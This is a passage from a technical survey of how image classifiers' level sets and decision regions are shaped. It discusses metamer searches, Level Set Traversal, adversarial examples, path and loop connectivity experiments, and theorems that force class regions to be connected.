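In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they could search the generator's full range. Here f is a unit's response, G the generator, z its input, c the desired response and D a measure of visual difference from I\*, an image at a local peak of the response:

minimise over z: |f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), I\*)

A negative β makes the search look for the most different image with response c, and a positive β makes it look for the most similar one. The team ran 792,000 searches, covering 60 units in each of six layers, 11 response levels and five kinds of search, with 40 repetitions of each combination.

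For units near the end of the network, the most different image found on the level set around a peak was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the most similar one. These level sets are therefore roughly round, at least by this measure of difference. Level sets in middle layers were much more elongated.

Searches from random starting points found images further from the peak than searches from the peak could reach. The distance was on average 1.53 and 1.62 times as great in two middle layers, and the ratio was higher for later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the level sets generally consist of several separate pieces.

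That conclusion depends on their assumption that a gradient search can reach every point of a connected piece. A search can also get stuck on a long or winding piece, so the gap does not prove that the pieces are separate. Level Set Traversal tests for a connection more directly, by moving from one chosen photograph towards another. The gap does show how much the starting point matters, because the unit, the response level and the goal were the same.

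### Which members a search returns

The two-pixel classifier shows how a search favours some members of a level set. Images with a difference of 0.6 form a line from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0.4), and their sums range from 0.6 to 1.4. A gradient search that starts from grey noise raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts, so the sum never changes. If both pixels start near 0.5, with the standard deviation of 0.05 that Feather and colleagues used, about 95% of the results fall on the middle 35% of the line. A search that starts from (0.9, 0.3) and maximises distance ends at (0.6, 0). Recombination produces an image with the same sum as the second picture.

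Changing the optimiser can have the same effect in a real network. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to the search in a standard AlexNet, without changing the network itself, people recognised its metamers more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained version. The smooth images also tended to match the activations somewhat less well, which may explain part of the gain.

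Recombining real pictures does not produce a fair sample either. Jacobsen and colleagues note that their images would follow the data distribution only if the scores and leftovers were statistically independent. In a network trained in the usual way, they are dependent because the leftovers predict the label. Many combinations therefore pair scores and leftovers that would rarely or never occur together in a photograph.

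A biased sample can prove that a level set contains images people cannot recognise, because one well-matched example is enough, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of the level set such images make up. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling could also exaggerate or hide differences between networks, if the search is more likely to follow one network's peculiar invariances than another's. They know of no reason to expect this but cannot rule it out. The finding that ℓ2 adversarial training makes the images more recognisable to people is less open to this objection, because it held for both metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze.

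Running a search many times does not necessarily solve the problem. Tausani and colleagues collected 500 stretched images for each of three layers, all for the class score of "chickadee". Using a method that allows for curved surfaces, they estimated that the images varied in 10 to 30 independent directions. The level set of a single score among the generator's pictures normally has 4,095 dimensions. Their estimate describes the images the search returned, but it is weak evidence of the level set's dimension, because an estimate from only 500 images can be too low and the search deliberately looked for extreme cases.

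## Following a level set from one photograph to a near-copy of another

A metamer or a stretched image of the kind Tausani and colleagues produced may lie very far from its reference, possibly in a separate piece of the level set. Balasubramanian and colleagues' Level Set Traversal starts at a source photograph and moves in small steps towards a target photograph of another class, checking at every step that the network is still confident in the source's class. It needs only gradients, so it also works on ordinary networks, which, unlike the one Jacobsen and colleagues built, cannot be run backwards.

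### Moving at right angles to the gradient

Let x be the current image, x_t the target and y the source's class. The method uses the gradient g of the loss −log p_y(x), which points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the confidence and is therefore also perpendicular to the level set. Each round goes as follows:

1. Find the difference between the target and the current image: Δ = x_t − x.
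2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along the gradient: Δ⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖₂²) g.
3. Move a fraction η of the remaining distance, to x + ηΔ⊥.
4. Add a small correction along −g to raise the confidence, changing no pixel value by more than a limit s.
5. If the confidence is now more than δ below the source's, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, begin the next round.

For ImageNet, the team set η to 0.01, s to 0.002 and δ to 0.2, and ran up to 400 rounds.

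Suppose the source is (0, 0), the target is (5, 0), and the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. The difference is (5, 0), its dot product with the gradient is 15, and ‖g‖₂² is 25. Removing the component along the gradient, (15/25) × (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4). With η = 1 and no correction, the step ends at (3.2, −2.4), which is the closest point to the target on this level set, at a distance of √(1.8² + 2.4²) = 3. With η = 0.01, the first step covers 1% of the same path, and each later step covers 1% of what remains.

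The miss is large in this example, 3 out of a distance of 5, because there are only two dimensions. In 150,528 dimensions, the component of a given difference along a randomly chosen direction is typically only about 1/388 of the difference's length. Removing the component along the gradient can leave almost all of the difference intact, although gradients are not random directions.

The correction is necessary because level sets curve, so a straight step gradually leaves them. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the average root-mean-square error (RMSE, the ℓ2 distance divided by √d) between the final image and the target was 0.008 with the correction and 0.093 without it. A correction one-tenth of the usual size worked about as well. The algorithm never lowers a confidence that has risen above the source's, so it explores a superlevel set more than a single level set.

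A traversal that stops far from the target does not prove that no path exists. Step 3 never moves the image away from the target, so a cup-shaped region of low confidence that opens toward the source can trap the search even if there is a way around it.

Running 400 rounds on 100 images took 102 seconds on one graphics card, four times as long as a 100-step adversarial attack. After only 10 rounds, the image still looks clearly different from the target. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to train networks on these images as adversarial training does on norm-bounded ones.

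### From a goose to a Scottish terrier

In the goose-to-terrier example, a standard ResNet-50 is 99.7% confident that the source photograph shows a goose and almost 100% confident that the target shows a Scottish terrier, according to the slides by Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*. The team ran the traversal for all 20 ordered pairs among five photographs: the goose, the terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver. For both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, every final image closely resembled the target but kept the source's label. A few of the final images for the adversarially trained network contained faint traces of the source.

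For a larger test, the team paired each of about 1,000 source photographs with five random targets from other classes. They also tested DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Both adversarially trained networks were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm. LPIPS in the table measures visual difference using AlexNet's activations and is zero for identical images.

| Network | RMSE to target | ℓ∞ distance to target | LPIPS |
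|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.219 |

For the standard ResNet-50, an RMSE of 0.008 is about two grey levels per colour value, or an ℓ2 distance of 3.1. Much of that distance remains only because the search stopped early. If each round closes 1% of the gap, 1.8% of it (0.99^400) is left after 400 rounds. The average errors after 100, 200 and 300 rounds were 0.141, 0.052 and 0.019, which fit this rate and imply a starting gap of about 0.385, or 150 in ℓ2. Stopping after 400 rounds would then leave an error of about 0.007 even if the level set passed through the target. When the team used steps of 5%, the error fell to 0.004, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6.

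Slow convergence at this rate cannot explain why the images for the adversarially trained networks ended up so much farther from their targets. For the robust ResNet-50, the ℓ2 distance was about 11, and at least one colour value was typically wrong by three quarters of the brightness range.

Balasubramanian and colleagues judged what people would see from similarity measures and their own inspection, without running a labelling experiment. For a standard network, an average difference of two grey levels leaves little doubt about what people would see. For the robust networks, labels from other people would be useful, because Gaziv and colleagues found that changes of length 9 designed on a robust network can begin to sway people's choices. The robust DeiT-S's images looked much more like the targets than the sources, but still contained visible traces of the sources.

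### What is new compared with a targeted attack

The final image is the target photograph of a terrier with a small change that makes the network classify it as a goose. Researchers have been able to make such targeted adversarial examples since the work of Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, so the end points of the traversal are not new for a standard network.

The size of the miss has a simple lower limit. It cannot be smaller than the shortest change that gives the target photograph the same confidence in "goose" as the final image. In a linear model with score w·x + b, a traversal that holds the score constant and runs to completion reaches this limit exactly:

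miss distance = |w·x_t − w·x_s| / ‖w‖₂

In the worked example, w is (3, 4), and the target and source have scores of 15 and 0 (taking b = 0). The shortest change that lowers the target's score to 0 is −(15/25) × (3, 4) = (−1.8, −2.4). It moves the target from (5, 0) to (3.2, −2.4), the same point that the traversal reached from the source. In this model, the miss distance depends on how easily the target can be perturbed, and on the source only through its score. This may also explain why robust networks have larger misses, since adversarial training makes such perturbations longer.

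The traversal shows that at least some of the "goose" images beside the terrier photograph are connected to a real goose through images that the network also confidently classifies as geese. A targeted attack starts at the terrier and never passes near a goose, so it cannot show whether the image it finds is connected to real geese in this way or lies in an isolated pocket of the region.

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 pairs of photographs and a standard ResNet-50. They used one attack that maximises confidence in the chosen class within a norm limit, and another that imitates the other photograph's activations in a hidden layer. In the example, each attack changed the terrier photograph slightly so that the network labelled it "goose". They then blended the result with the real goose photograph in varying proportions to trace the straight line between the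 two images. The median confidence in "goose" was high at both ends but fell close to zero in between. On the straight line from a source photograph to the traversal's final image, it stayed close to 1.

A later experiment on a different network suggests that the drop is characteristic of adversarial images and is not as large on every long line. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) tested GoogLeNet on 5,000 pairs of real photographs of the same class and 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial image with the same predicted class. The median drop between two real photographs was to 63% of the confidence at the less confident end, compared with 0.5% between a real photograph and an adversarial image. These percentages are calculated from the losses in the paper.

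Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks are insufficient on their own for studying level sets. That is fair for the attacks they tested, but those attacks miss the connected images because their objectives don't reward a straight, high-confidence path to a goose, not because of the norm limit. The traversal's final images were on average only 0.046 from their targets in ℓ∞, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the terrier photograph would contain most such images. An attack that also penalized low confidence along the path might find the same images as the traversal.

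The drop in confidence also does not prove that the attacked image is in a separate piece, because Vrabel and colleagues connected real and adversarial images by bent paths. In a linear model, confidence would not drop, since it is constant on a straight line between two equally confident images. The contrast between the two methods must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

### Straight lines do not make the whole set a star

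The traversal can follow a bent path, but confidence usually also stays high along a straight line from the source to the final image. For the standard ResNet-50, confidence averaged 0.96 along these lines, compared with 0.99 at the source. It drops rapidly when the line is extended slightly beyond the final image.

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this as a star-like substructure of the superlevel set, with the source at the centre and an arm reaching towards each target. They think there may be as many arms as there are images in all the other classes. They define a set S as star-like if it has a centre s₀ that can be joined to every member by a straight line within the set:

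λs₀ + (1 − λ)x is in S for every x in S and every λ from 0 to 1

The paper's word "substructure" is important because any collection of straight lines from one point is star-like, whatever the shape of the set around it. A ring, for example, contains many straight lines from any point inside its band, but no point can be joined to all the others by straight lines without crossing the hole. The arms are informative because they are long, typically about 150 in ℓ2, and end beside photographs of other classes.

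The 1,000-pair comparison is evidence that the whole superlevel set is not star-like around a typical photograph. The real goose and the attacked terrier are both in the set of images that the network classifies as geese with high confidence, but the straight line between them leaves that set. The set might be star-like around another image, but nobody has shown that such an image exists.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also drew a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports in an earlier paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019). They trained a network to distinguish ships from planes and drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified test ships. They found that 89% of the lines stayed within the "ship" region, and that chains of such lines connected all the ships. They took this to mean that the region is star-shaped. Their result shows that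 the ships lie in one connected piece, but a star-shaped region must also have a centre from which the straight line to every point in the region stays inside it.

The search also affects how straight the connections are. Balasubramanian and colleagues smooth the corrections by averaging them over successive rounds, and they say this is why the final images are often connected to the source by a straight line. Taking 100 steps of 4% instead of 400 steps of 1% left the final images equally close to their targets but raised the average confidence along the lines from 0.96 to 0.993. A low average for one setting may therefore reflect the search's route more than the region.

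Checking a line at a limited number of points can miss a narrow gap. On CIFAR-10, the team used ten interpolations between each source and final image. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend choosing the spacing between points from a bound on how fast the network's output can change. Frequent wide gaps are unlikely because they would have lowered the published averages, but occasional narrow ones remain possible.

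A geometric argument makes the long arms less surprising. A ReLU network divides image space into a very large number of small pieces and is linear within each one. A line that crosses n pieces stays on the level set only if its direction is perpendicular to n gradients, which normally leaves d − n independent directions, where d is the number of values in the image. For a photograph of 150,528 values, even 10,000 pieces would leave more than 140,000 directions. This explains how a long straight change can leave the network's output unchanged, but not why such a change exists towards almost any photograph.

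### Adversarially trained networks far from the training ball

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether the space between two arms also belongs to the superlevel set. They used triangles whose corners are a source photograph and two of its final images, for example the goose, the near-copy of the terrier and the near-copy of the cleaver. The points inside each triangle are blends of all three images. The team measured the confidence in the source's class at 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle.

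| Network | Confidence at source | Average along the lines | Average over the triangle | Share of triangle at most 0.2 below source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 53% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 85% |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 71% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 63% |

The high-confidence points along the arms raise the standard ResNet-50's averages. A triangular grid of 66 points has 21 on the two sides that start at the source. If confidence averages 0.96 at those points, it averages about 0.37 at the other 45. The same calculation for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 gives 0.78. Confidence therefore falls considerably between the arms for the standard network but stays high over most of the triangle for the robust one.

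The robust network's triangles are slightly smaller because its final images are further from their targets, but this does not explain the difference. Stopping the standard network's search after 200 rounds left its final images even further from their targets (RMSE 0.052) than the robust network's, yet raised its triangle average only to 0.70.

Adversarial training had required this network to keep its label constant only within an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255. The farthest points of that ball, its corners, are at an ℓ2 distance of 6 from its centre, while the triangles extend about 150 from the source. Balasubramanian and colleagues use "under-sensitivity" for a network's failure to respond to large changes, and they conclude that adversarial training makes it worse far outside the region the training was meant to control.

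High confidence inside a triangle is not always an error, however. "Goose" may still be the right label for a blend that is mostly goose, and people might recognise the bird even when it is fainter. The source contributes more than half of the blend at only 15 of the 66 points, or 23%. The robust ResNet-50's confidence is at most 0.2 below its confidence on the source at 85% of the points. So at least 62% of all points are blends in which the source contributes half or less, yet the network still confidently assigns them to the source's class. How many of these count as invariance failures depends on what people see in them.

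Adversarial training raised the triangle average for ResNet-50 but lowered it for DeiT-S, from 0.68 to 0.59. The robust DeiT-S has a larger share of its triangles within 0.3 of the source's confidence, 76% against 73% without adversarial training, but its source confidence is lower, so the cutoff is lower too.

The results on CIFAR-10 have the same difficulty. For three adversarially trained WideResNets, confidence was at most 0.1 below its value at the source over more than 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for a standard WideResNet. But the robust networks' average confidence at the source was only 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.99 for the standard network. Their average over the triangle was 0.79 to 0.89, similar to the standard network's 0.86. All three were on average more confident about the blends than about the source photographs, possibly because the correction step keeps raising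 the confidence during the traversal. Their final images were also at least five times as far from the targets as the standard network's.

The evidence that adversarial training widens the high-confidence region is clear for ResNet-50 but mixed for the other networks. In every comparison, the robust networks also produced poorer copies of the targets. A network can therefore be less sensitive over a wide area and still require larger changes to a terrier photograph before it classifies it as a goose.

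Balasubramanian and colleagues use a linear map f(x) = Ax to explain how the two kinds of failure could be connected. Suppose a change of length 1 moves the output by 10 in the most sensitive direction and by 0.1 in the least sensitive one. Dividing A by 10 to make the map robust reduces these effects to 1 and 0.01, so the map now almost ignores changes in the second direction. The trade-off results from the large ratio between the two sensitivities, which rescaling does not change. Training that reduced this ratio could avoid the trade-off, so the argument does not show that every robust network must be under-sensitive.

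### Walking without a target

Other methods explore sets of equal output without aiming at a target photograph. In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) hold all of a transformer's outputs fixed instead of one confidence. They calculate the Jacobian J, which contains the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and find the directions v for which JᵀJv = 0. A very small step in any of these directions changes no output. Their program takes a step in one of them, chosen at random, then recalculates J. The steps are taken in the transformer's input embeddings, so the results have to be decoded back into images. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of inputs, whereas Level Set Traversal needs only one gradient per step.

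*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) applies random walks of this kind to MNIST. Holding ten outputs fixed leaves 784 − 10 = 774 dimensions to explore, so a walk rarely visits the same image again (the estimated chance is about 0.06%). But it also makes slow progress, and after 400 steps of length 1.5 it is typically only about 30 from its starting point. Level Set Traversal begins with steps of about that length and covers almost 150 in the same number of rounds.

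For some networks, part of the level set can be found without a walk. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a first layer that multiplies the image by a matrix A and outputs fewer numbers than it receives. Adding a change v with Av = 0 to any image, however large the change, leaves this layer's output the same, so the rest of the network receives the same input. In tests on CIFAR-10, the largest such changes moved the network's outputs by less than 10^−14, which is rounding error, while Gaussian noise of the same nominal size moved them by 5.0.

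These changes need no correction along the way, but they can turn a goose into an arbitrary target only if the first layer happens to erase the whole difference between the two pictures. Many networks have no such changes in their first layer. ResNet-50's first layer, for example, turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 numbers, and by the rule Chen and colleagues prove for convolutional layers, a layer that expands its input this way normally loses no information. The insensitivity that Level Set Traversal finds in ResNet-50 must then arise in later layers, where the directions the network is insensitive to can differ from image to image.

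## Testing whether a class region is in one piece

Level Set Traversal finds a path from one photograph to a near-copy of another, but a few such paths do not show whether all the images in a decision region are connected. Two definitions from topology make the question precise. A set is path-connected if a continuous path inside the set joins any two of its points. It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop in the set can shrink to a point without leaving the set.

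A disc is both path-connected and simply connected, while two separate discs are neither. An annulus, the flat ring between two concentric circles, is path-connected but not simply connected. A path within the ring joins any two of its points, but a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring.

A region can be path-connected without being simply connected in high-dimensional spaces too. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that removing a (d − 2)-dimensional set from d-dimensional space, such as a line from three-dimensional space, leaves a path-connected set in which some loops cannot shrink to a point. A ball with a hollow centre is simply connected, because a loop can slide around the cavity. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) describes a region by its Betti numbers, β₀ to β_{d−1}. β₀ counts the separate pieces, β₁ counts the holes that a loop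 can wind around, and the rest count higher-dimensional cavities. Testing paths gives evidence about β₀ and testing loops gives evidence about β₁, which leaves 150,526 Betti numbers untested when the inputs are large photographs.

### Repaired straight paths

In 2017, many researchers believed that a network's regions were small islands around the data. Fawzi and colleagues tested this by trying to join pairs of images with the same predicted label. Their program works as follows:

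1. Draw a straight line between the two images. If its midpoint has another label, move the midpoint into the region by the smallest change that works.
2. Test closely spaced points along the two halves of the path.
3. If any test point has the wrong label, treat each half as a new pair and start again.

The test on CaffeNet used 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ImageNet photographs, a photograph and an adversarial image with the same label, and a photograph and random noise perturbed to get the photograph's label. The program found a path every time. If the pairs are independent, 1,000 successes imply with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of similar pairs. The test could still miss a small, separate piece of the region that contains no photographs and that no perturbed image reaches.

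The paths are almost straight. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) reports that they have an average of 10 intermediate points and are only 1.0001 times as long as the straight-line distance. Results were similar with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The regions are not convex, however. A convex region contains every straight line between its points, and therefore every blend of two photographs in it, but a random blend of two photographs from the same region stayed in it only about 80% of the time. Blends of five or more usually left it.

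Moving the midpoint of a straight path sideways by 0.7% of the distance between the images would lengthen the path by that much. For photographs 150 apart in ℓ2, the move is about 1, roughly the size of a targeted adversarial perturbation. Moving a midpoint into the class region is the same operation as making such a perturbation, so the nearby boundaries that make a network vulnerable also make its paths easy to repair. An adversarially trained network should need larger repairs, but the published path tests cover only networks without adversarial training.

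The test points were 10,000 times closer together than the two images, so for photographs 150 apart, the points were 0.015 apart. Fawzi and colleagues consider this spacing conservative but acknowledge that it doesn't formally guarantee the result.

### Barriers between confident images

Vrabel and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the loss, −log p for the chosen class, to stay below 0.001 along the whole path, which means a confidence of at least 99.9%. Their paths therefore lie in a superlevel set, the set of inputs where p is above a threshold, which can be in several pieces even if the decision region is in one. Similarly, when a ridge joins two mountain peaks, the land above sea level is in one piece but the land higher than the ridge is in two.

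The method comes from research on network weights, where low-loss paths often join separately trained networks. Here, the network stays fixed and the image changes. Let A and C be two images that GoogLeNet confidently assigns to the same class. The method computes the loss at 1,000 points on the straight line between them and picks the highest, B. The rise in loss around B is the barrier. A gradient search then changes B to lower the loss, moving only at right angles to the line. The search also penalises large changes and sharp differences between adjacent pixels. The result, B′, is nearly indistinguishable from B, and the path A → B′ → C replaces the straight line. If smaller barriers remain on either half, the method repeats these steps there.

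Two photographs usually needed one repair. Joining a photograph of a golf ball to a picture of a revolver that the network labelled "golf ball" took more, because substantial barriers remained on both halves after the first. The 5,000 pairs of each kind described earlier show how general the difference is:

| Loss on the straight line | Two photographs | Photograph and adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
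| Mean barrier height | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Median barrier height | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Mean rise above the less confident end | 1.00 | 5.19 |

The mean heights correspond to confidences of about 10% for photographs and 0.3% for adversarial images. The less confident photograph in each pair already had an average loss of 1.27, which is more than half of the 2.27. The rise above the less confident end is therefore the better comparison, and it is five times as large for adversarial images.

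These figures are all for straight lines before any repair. Vrabel and colleagues say they could always find a low-loss path for the examples they tried, but they do not report running the repair on all 10,000 pairs.

They suggest that adversarial images lie near the edge of the set of confident images because they started out as pictures of something else. It may also be because a blend of two golf balls still resembles a golf ball, whereas the other blend is half revolver. But a visible second object does not always create a barrier, since confidence stayed high along the lines from a goose to the near-copy of a terrier.

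The barriers are distinctive enough to help detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector based mainly on the shape of the loss curve reached 93.7% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for small perturbations, but only 69.8% against the one-step gradient method. The detector was not tested against attackers who know how it works.

### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that class regions are connected mostly because of high dimension, and that this does not require training. Their argument borrows from percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a large grid form long chains. If each cell of a two-dimensional square grid is filled with probability p, long chains appear only when p exceeds about 0.59. As the number of dimensions d grows, each cell has more neighbours, and the threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/d.

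To apply this to a network, they divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly varies within any of them. Each cube gets a label for the range that its output falls in. If the labels were independent and each had probability p, the chance that a cube lies outside the large connected cluster with its label would be about e^(−dp). With p = 0.01 and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image, that is about 5 in 100 trillion. The conjecture is that in an untrained network, for two inputs with nearly equal outputs:

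P(a path of nearly constant output joins them) = 1 − O(e^(−dδ̃))

Here δ̃ is proportional to δ, the variation in output that the path may have.

The team acknowledges that the labels are not independent, because a network gives similar outputs to nearby inputs. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely, but it does not guarantee them. For example, a function that repeatedly rises and falls with the brightness of one pixel also gives similar outputs to nearby inputs, but its high values lie in separate parallel slabs, however many other pixels there are. A proof would have to show that random networks rarely behave like this.

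Direct evidence on whether a class region is in one piece is limited. In an untrained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-sized images, gradient searches from noise produced two inputs with very low loss for the same class. Two rounds of repair produced a path between them of four straight segments, with loss below 0.001 throughout. The search for suitable inputs failed on an untrained GoogLeNet, whose inputs have 49 times as many values.

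### Filling a loop with a surface

A path between two images cannot show whether a region has a hole, as an annulus does. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a loop, using the repaired paths of Fawzi and colleagues. They tried to fill the loop with a surface inside the region. If such a surface exists, the loop can shrink across it to a point.

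The surface starts as a blend of the four images x₁ to x₄, with u and v running from 0 to 1:

Q(u, v) = (1 − u)(1 − v)x₁ + u(1 − v)x₂ + uv x₃ + (1 − u)v x₄

The program classifies a grid of points on this patch and accepts the patch if they all have the right label. Otherwise it splits the patch into four. If a new interior corner has the wrong label, a search similar to DeepFool moves it back into the region. The program then repeats this process on each smaller patch, for up to 14 levels of splitting, while the loop stays fixed.

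It also accepts any patch whose four corners have the right label and are at most τ apart, without testing the interior. τ is usually half a grey level, measured as the root-mean-square difference over all colour values. If any patch reaches the last level without meeting either condition, the loop counts as unresolved.

The team tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in each of six networks. The program filled all 6,000:

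| Network | Loops filled | Filled without splitting | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The total includes 61 loops that the team completed after the main run because of unusable images or missing output files. No loop needed more than 10 levels.

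The number of patches is a poor measure of a region's complexity. When the team joined the same four images in a different order, about one class in five went from needing splits to not needing them, or the reverse.

#### Trained and random networks

The program failed on some loops in untrained networks. Swaminathan and Akgün trained two copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared them with two untrained copies. An untrained copy gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score to get enough variety in the labels. The program filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the adjusted untrained ones. The other 643 reached the last level of splitting without being filled.

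The initial blend explains some of the difference. On average, 82% of its tested points had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the random ones, so the program had much more to repair in the random networks. An unresolved loop may surround a hole, or there may be a suitable surface that the program cannot find. Subtracting the average scores also changes the regions, so training may not account for the whole difference.

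The program could start on a surface only after joining the four images, so it had already found same-label paths around all 643 unresolved loops. This is consistent with the conjecture that untrained networks have connected regions, although the conjecture does not cover the adjusted scores. It also shows that the program can find the paths around a loop without resolving the loop.

#### Holes below the resolution

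To test whether the method can detect a hole, the team applied it to an artificial region that is an annulus in two of the 3,072 input dimensions and unlimited in the others. A loop around the hole should be impossible to fill, and the program left it unresolved when the hole's radius was 0.5, 1, 4 or 12 grey levels. At radii of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the program filled the loop and missed the hole, because four corners less than τ apart can surround a hole that small and the program does not check the points between them. It easily filled a second loop, which did not go around the hole, at every radius.

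Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in an image by half a grey level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.76. Some adversarial perturbations are much smaller, such as the change of 0.024 that made a classifier label a panda an "indri" in experiments by Ford and colleagues. An accepted patch can therefore be wide enough to contain points with other labels. When Swaminathan and Akgün tested two finished surfaces for Swin-T more densely, six of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches that the program had accepted because of their size. A slightly different surface might avoid these points, but the one that the program returned was not entirely inside the region.

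Smaller values of τ make the test stricter but require more computation. On 112 loops that the program filled at every setting, reducing τ from 1 to 0.125 increased the average number of patches from 820 to 29,514, or about 3.3 times for each halving. The number would roughly double if the surface needed fine patches only along a few curves, and quadruple if it needed them everywhere. The parts that need fine patches therefore seem to cover substantial areas. At τ = 0.125, the program filled 118 of 121 loops, and in the other three it could not move a corner back into the region.

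Simple connectedness also requires that every loop in the region can be filled without leaving it, and the loops tested were nearly the easiest to fill. Their sides were almost straight lines between photographs, so in the trained networks the obvious surface often needed only small corrections. A harder test would search for loops that are difficult to fill, as an adversarial attack searches for errors. The results still show that holes wider than the test's resolution are uncommon among blends of same-class photographs.

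### Architectures that force connected regions

Some networks have connected regions whatever they learn. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove this for ordinary layered networks under three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more units than the layer before it, so none has more units than the image has numbers.
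- The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is continuous and strictly increasing, and its outputs cover all real numbers.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank, so no row or column is redundant beyond what the matrix's shape requires.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points assigned to a class are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is in one piece. Reversing the activation function is continuous, so it keeps the set connected. Reversing the weights only extends the set along directions that don't affect the layer's output. Repeating both steps for each layer gives a connected region in the input space, whether the weights are trained or random.

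The width limit cannot be raised. With two inputs, a network with two hidden units always has connected regions, but Nguyen and colleagues trained one with three hidden units whose region was in separate pieces. The condition on the activation function also matters. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant, meets it, but the ordinary ReLU does not, and the team constructed a narrow ReLU network with a disconnected region.

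Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove a weaker result that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every region extends to infinity. No class can then be completely enclosed by another, and in their experiments such networks never perfectly separated an inner sphere from an outer one. A region may still consist of several separate pieces. Even a region that is connected in the whole space can be in several pieces inside the cube of valid images, if those pieces connect only outside the cube.

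None of the networks in the path and loop experiments meets the conditions of the theorem by Nguyen and colleagues. The CIFAR-100 network uses ReLU, and its first layer turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. The simplest network that Vrabel and colleagues tested, a chain of fully connected layers, also uses ReLU and has 4,096 units in its first hidden layer for 3,072 inputs. CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 use ReLU too, while EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the two transformers use activation functions that dip slightly before they rise. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results, and these networks could in principle have had disconnected regions.

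### What lies along the path

A connected class region can contain a network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Fawzi and colleagues also found paths from photographs of a puma to perturbed noise that the network labels "puma". Vrabel and colleagues joined a synthetic image that partly resembled a golf ball to another that contained only noise-like patterns, and GoogLeNet classified both as golf balls with almost complete confidence. Connectedness is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a coherent idea of each class, but these connections are further evidence that the mistakes do not lie in isolated pockets.

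The path between two photographs passes through unrealistic images, even when both photographs belong to the same class. The midpoint between two photographs of geese looks like a double exposure, with two faint birds and two overlapping backgrounds. The experiments check only the network's label along the path, so they cannot show whether people would still see a goose. A path through realistic images, such as video frames of a goose turning its head, would be better evidence that the network handles natural variation correctly.

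Sometimes a class region is connected when it should not be. Nguyen and colleagues made a small dataset by rotating one handwritten 1. Digits tilted by at most 5 degrees formed one class, and digits tilted by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the other. The tilted digits should therefore occupy two separate pieces, with the upright digits between them. The team trained a leaky ReLU network with 784 hidden units, as many as there are pixels, and it classified every training image correctly. Its weight matrices had full rank, so by the theorem the region for tilted digits had to be connected.

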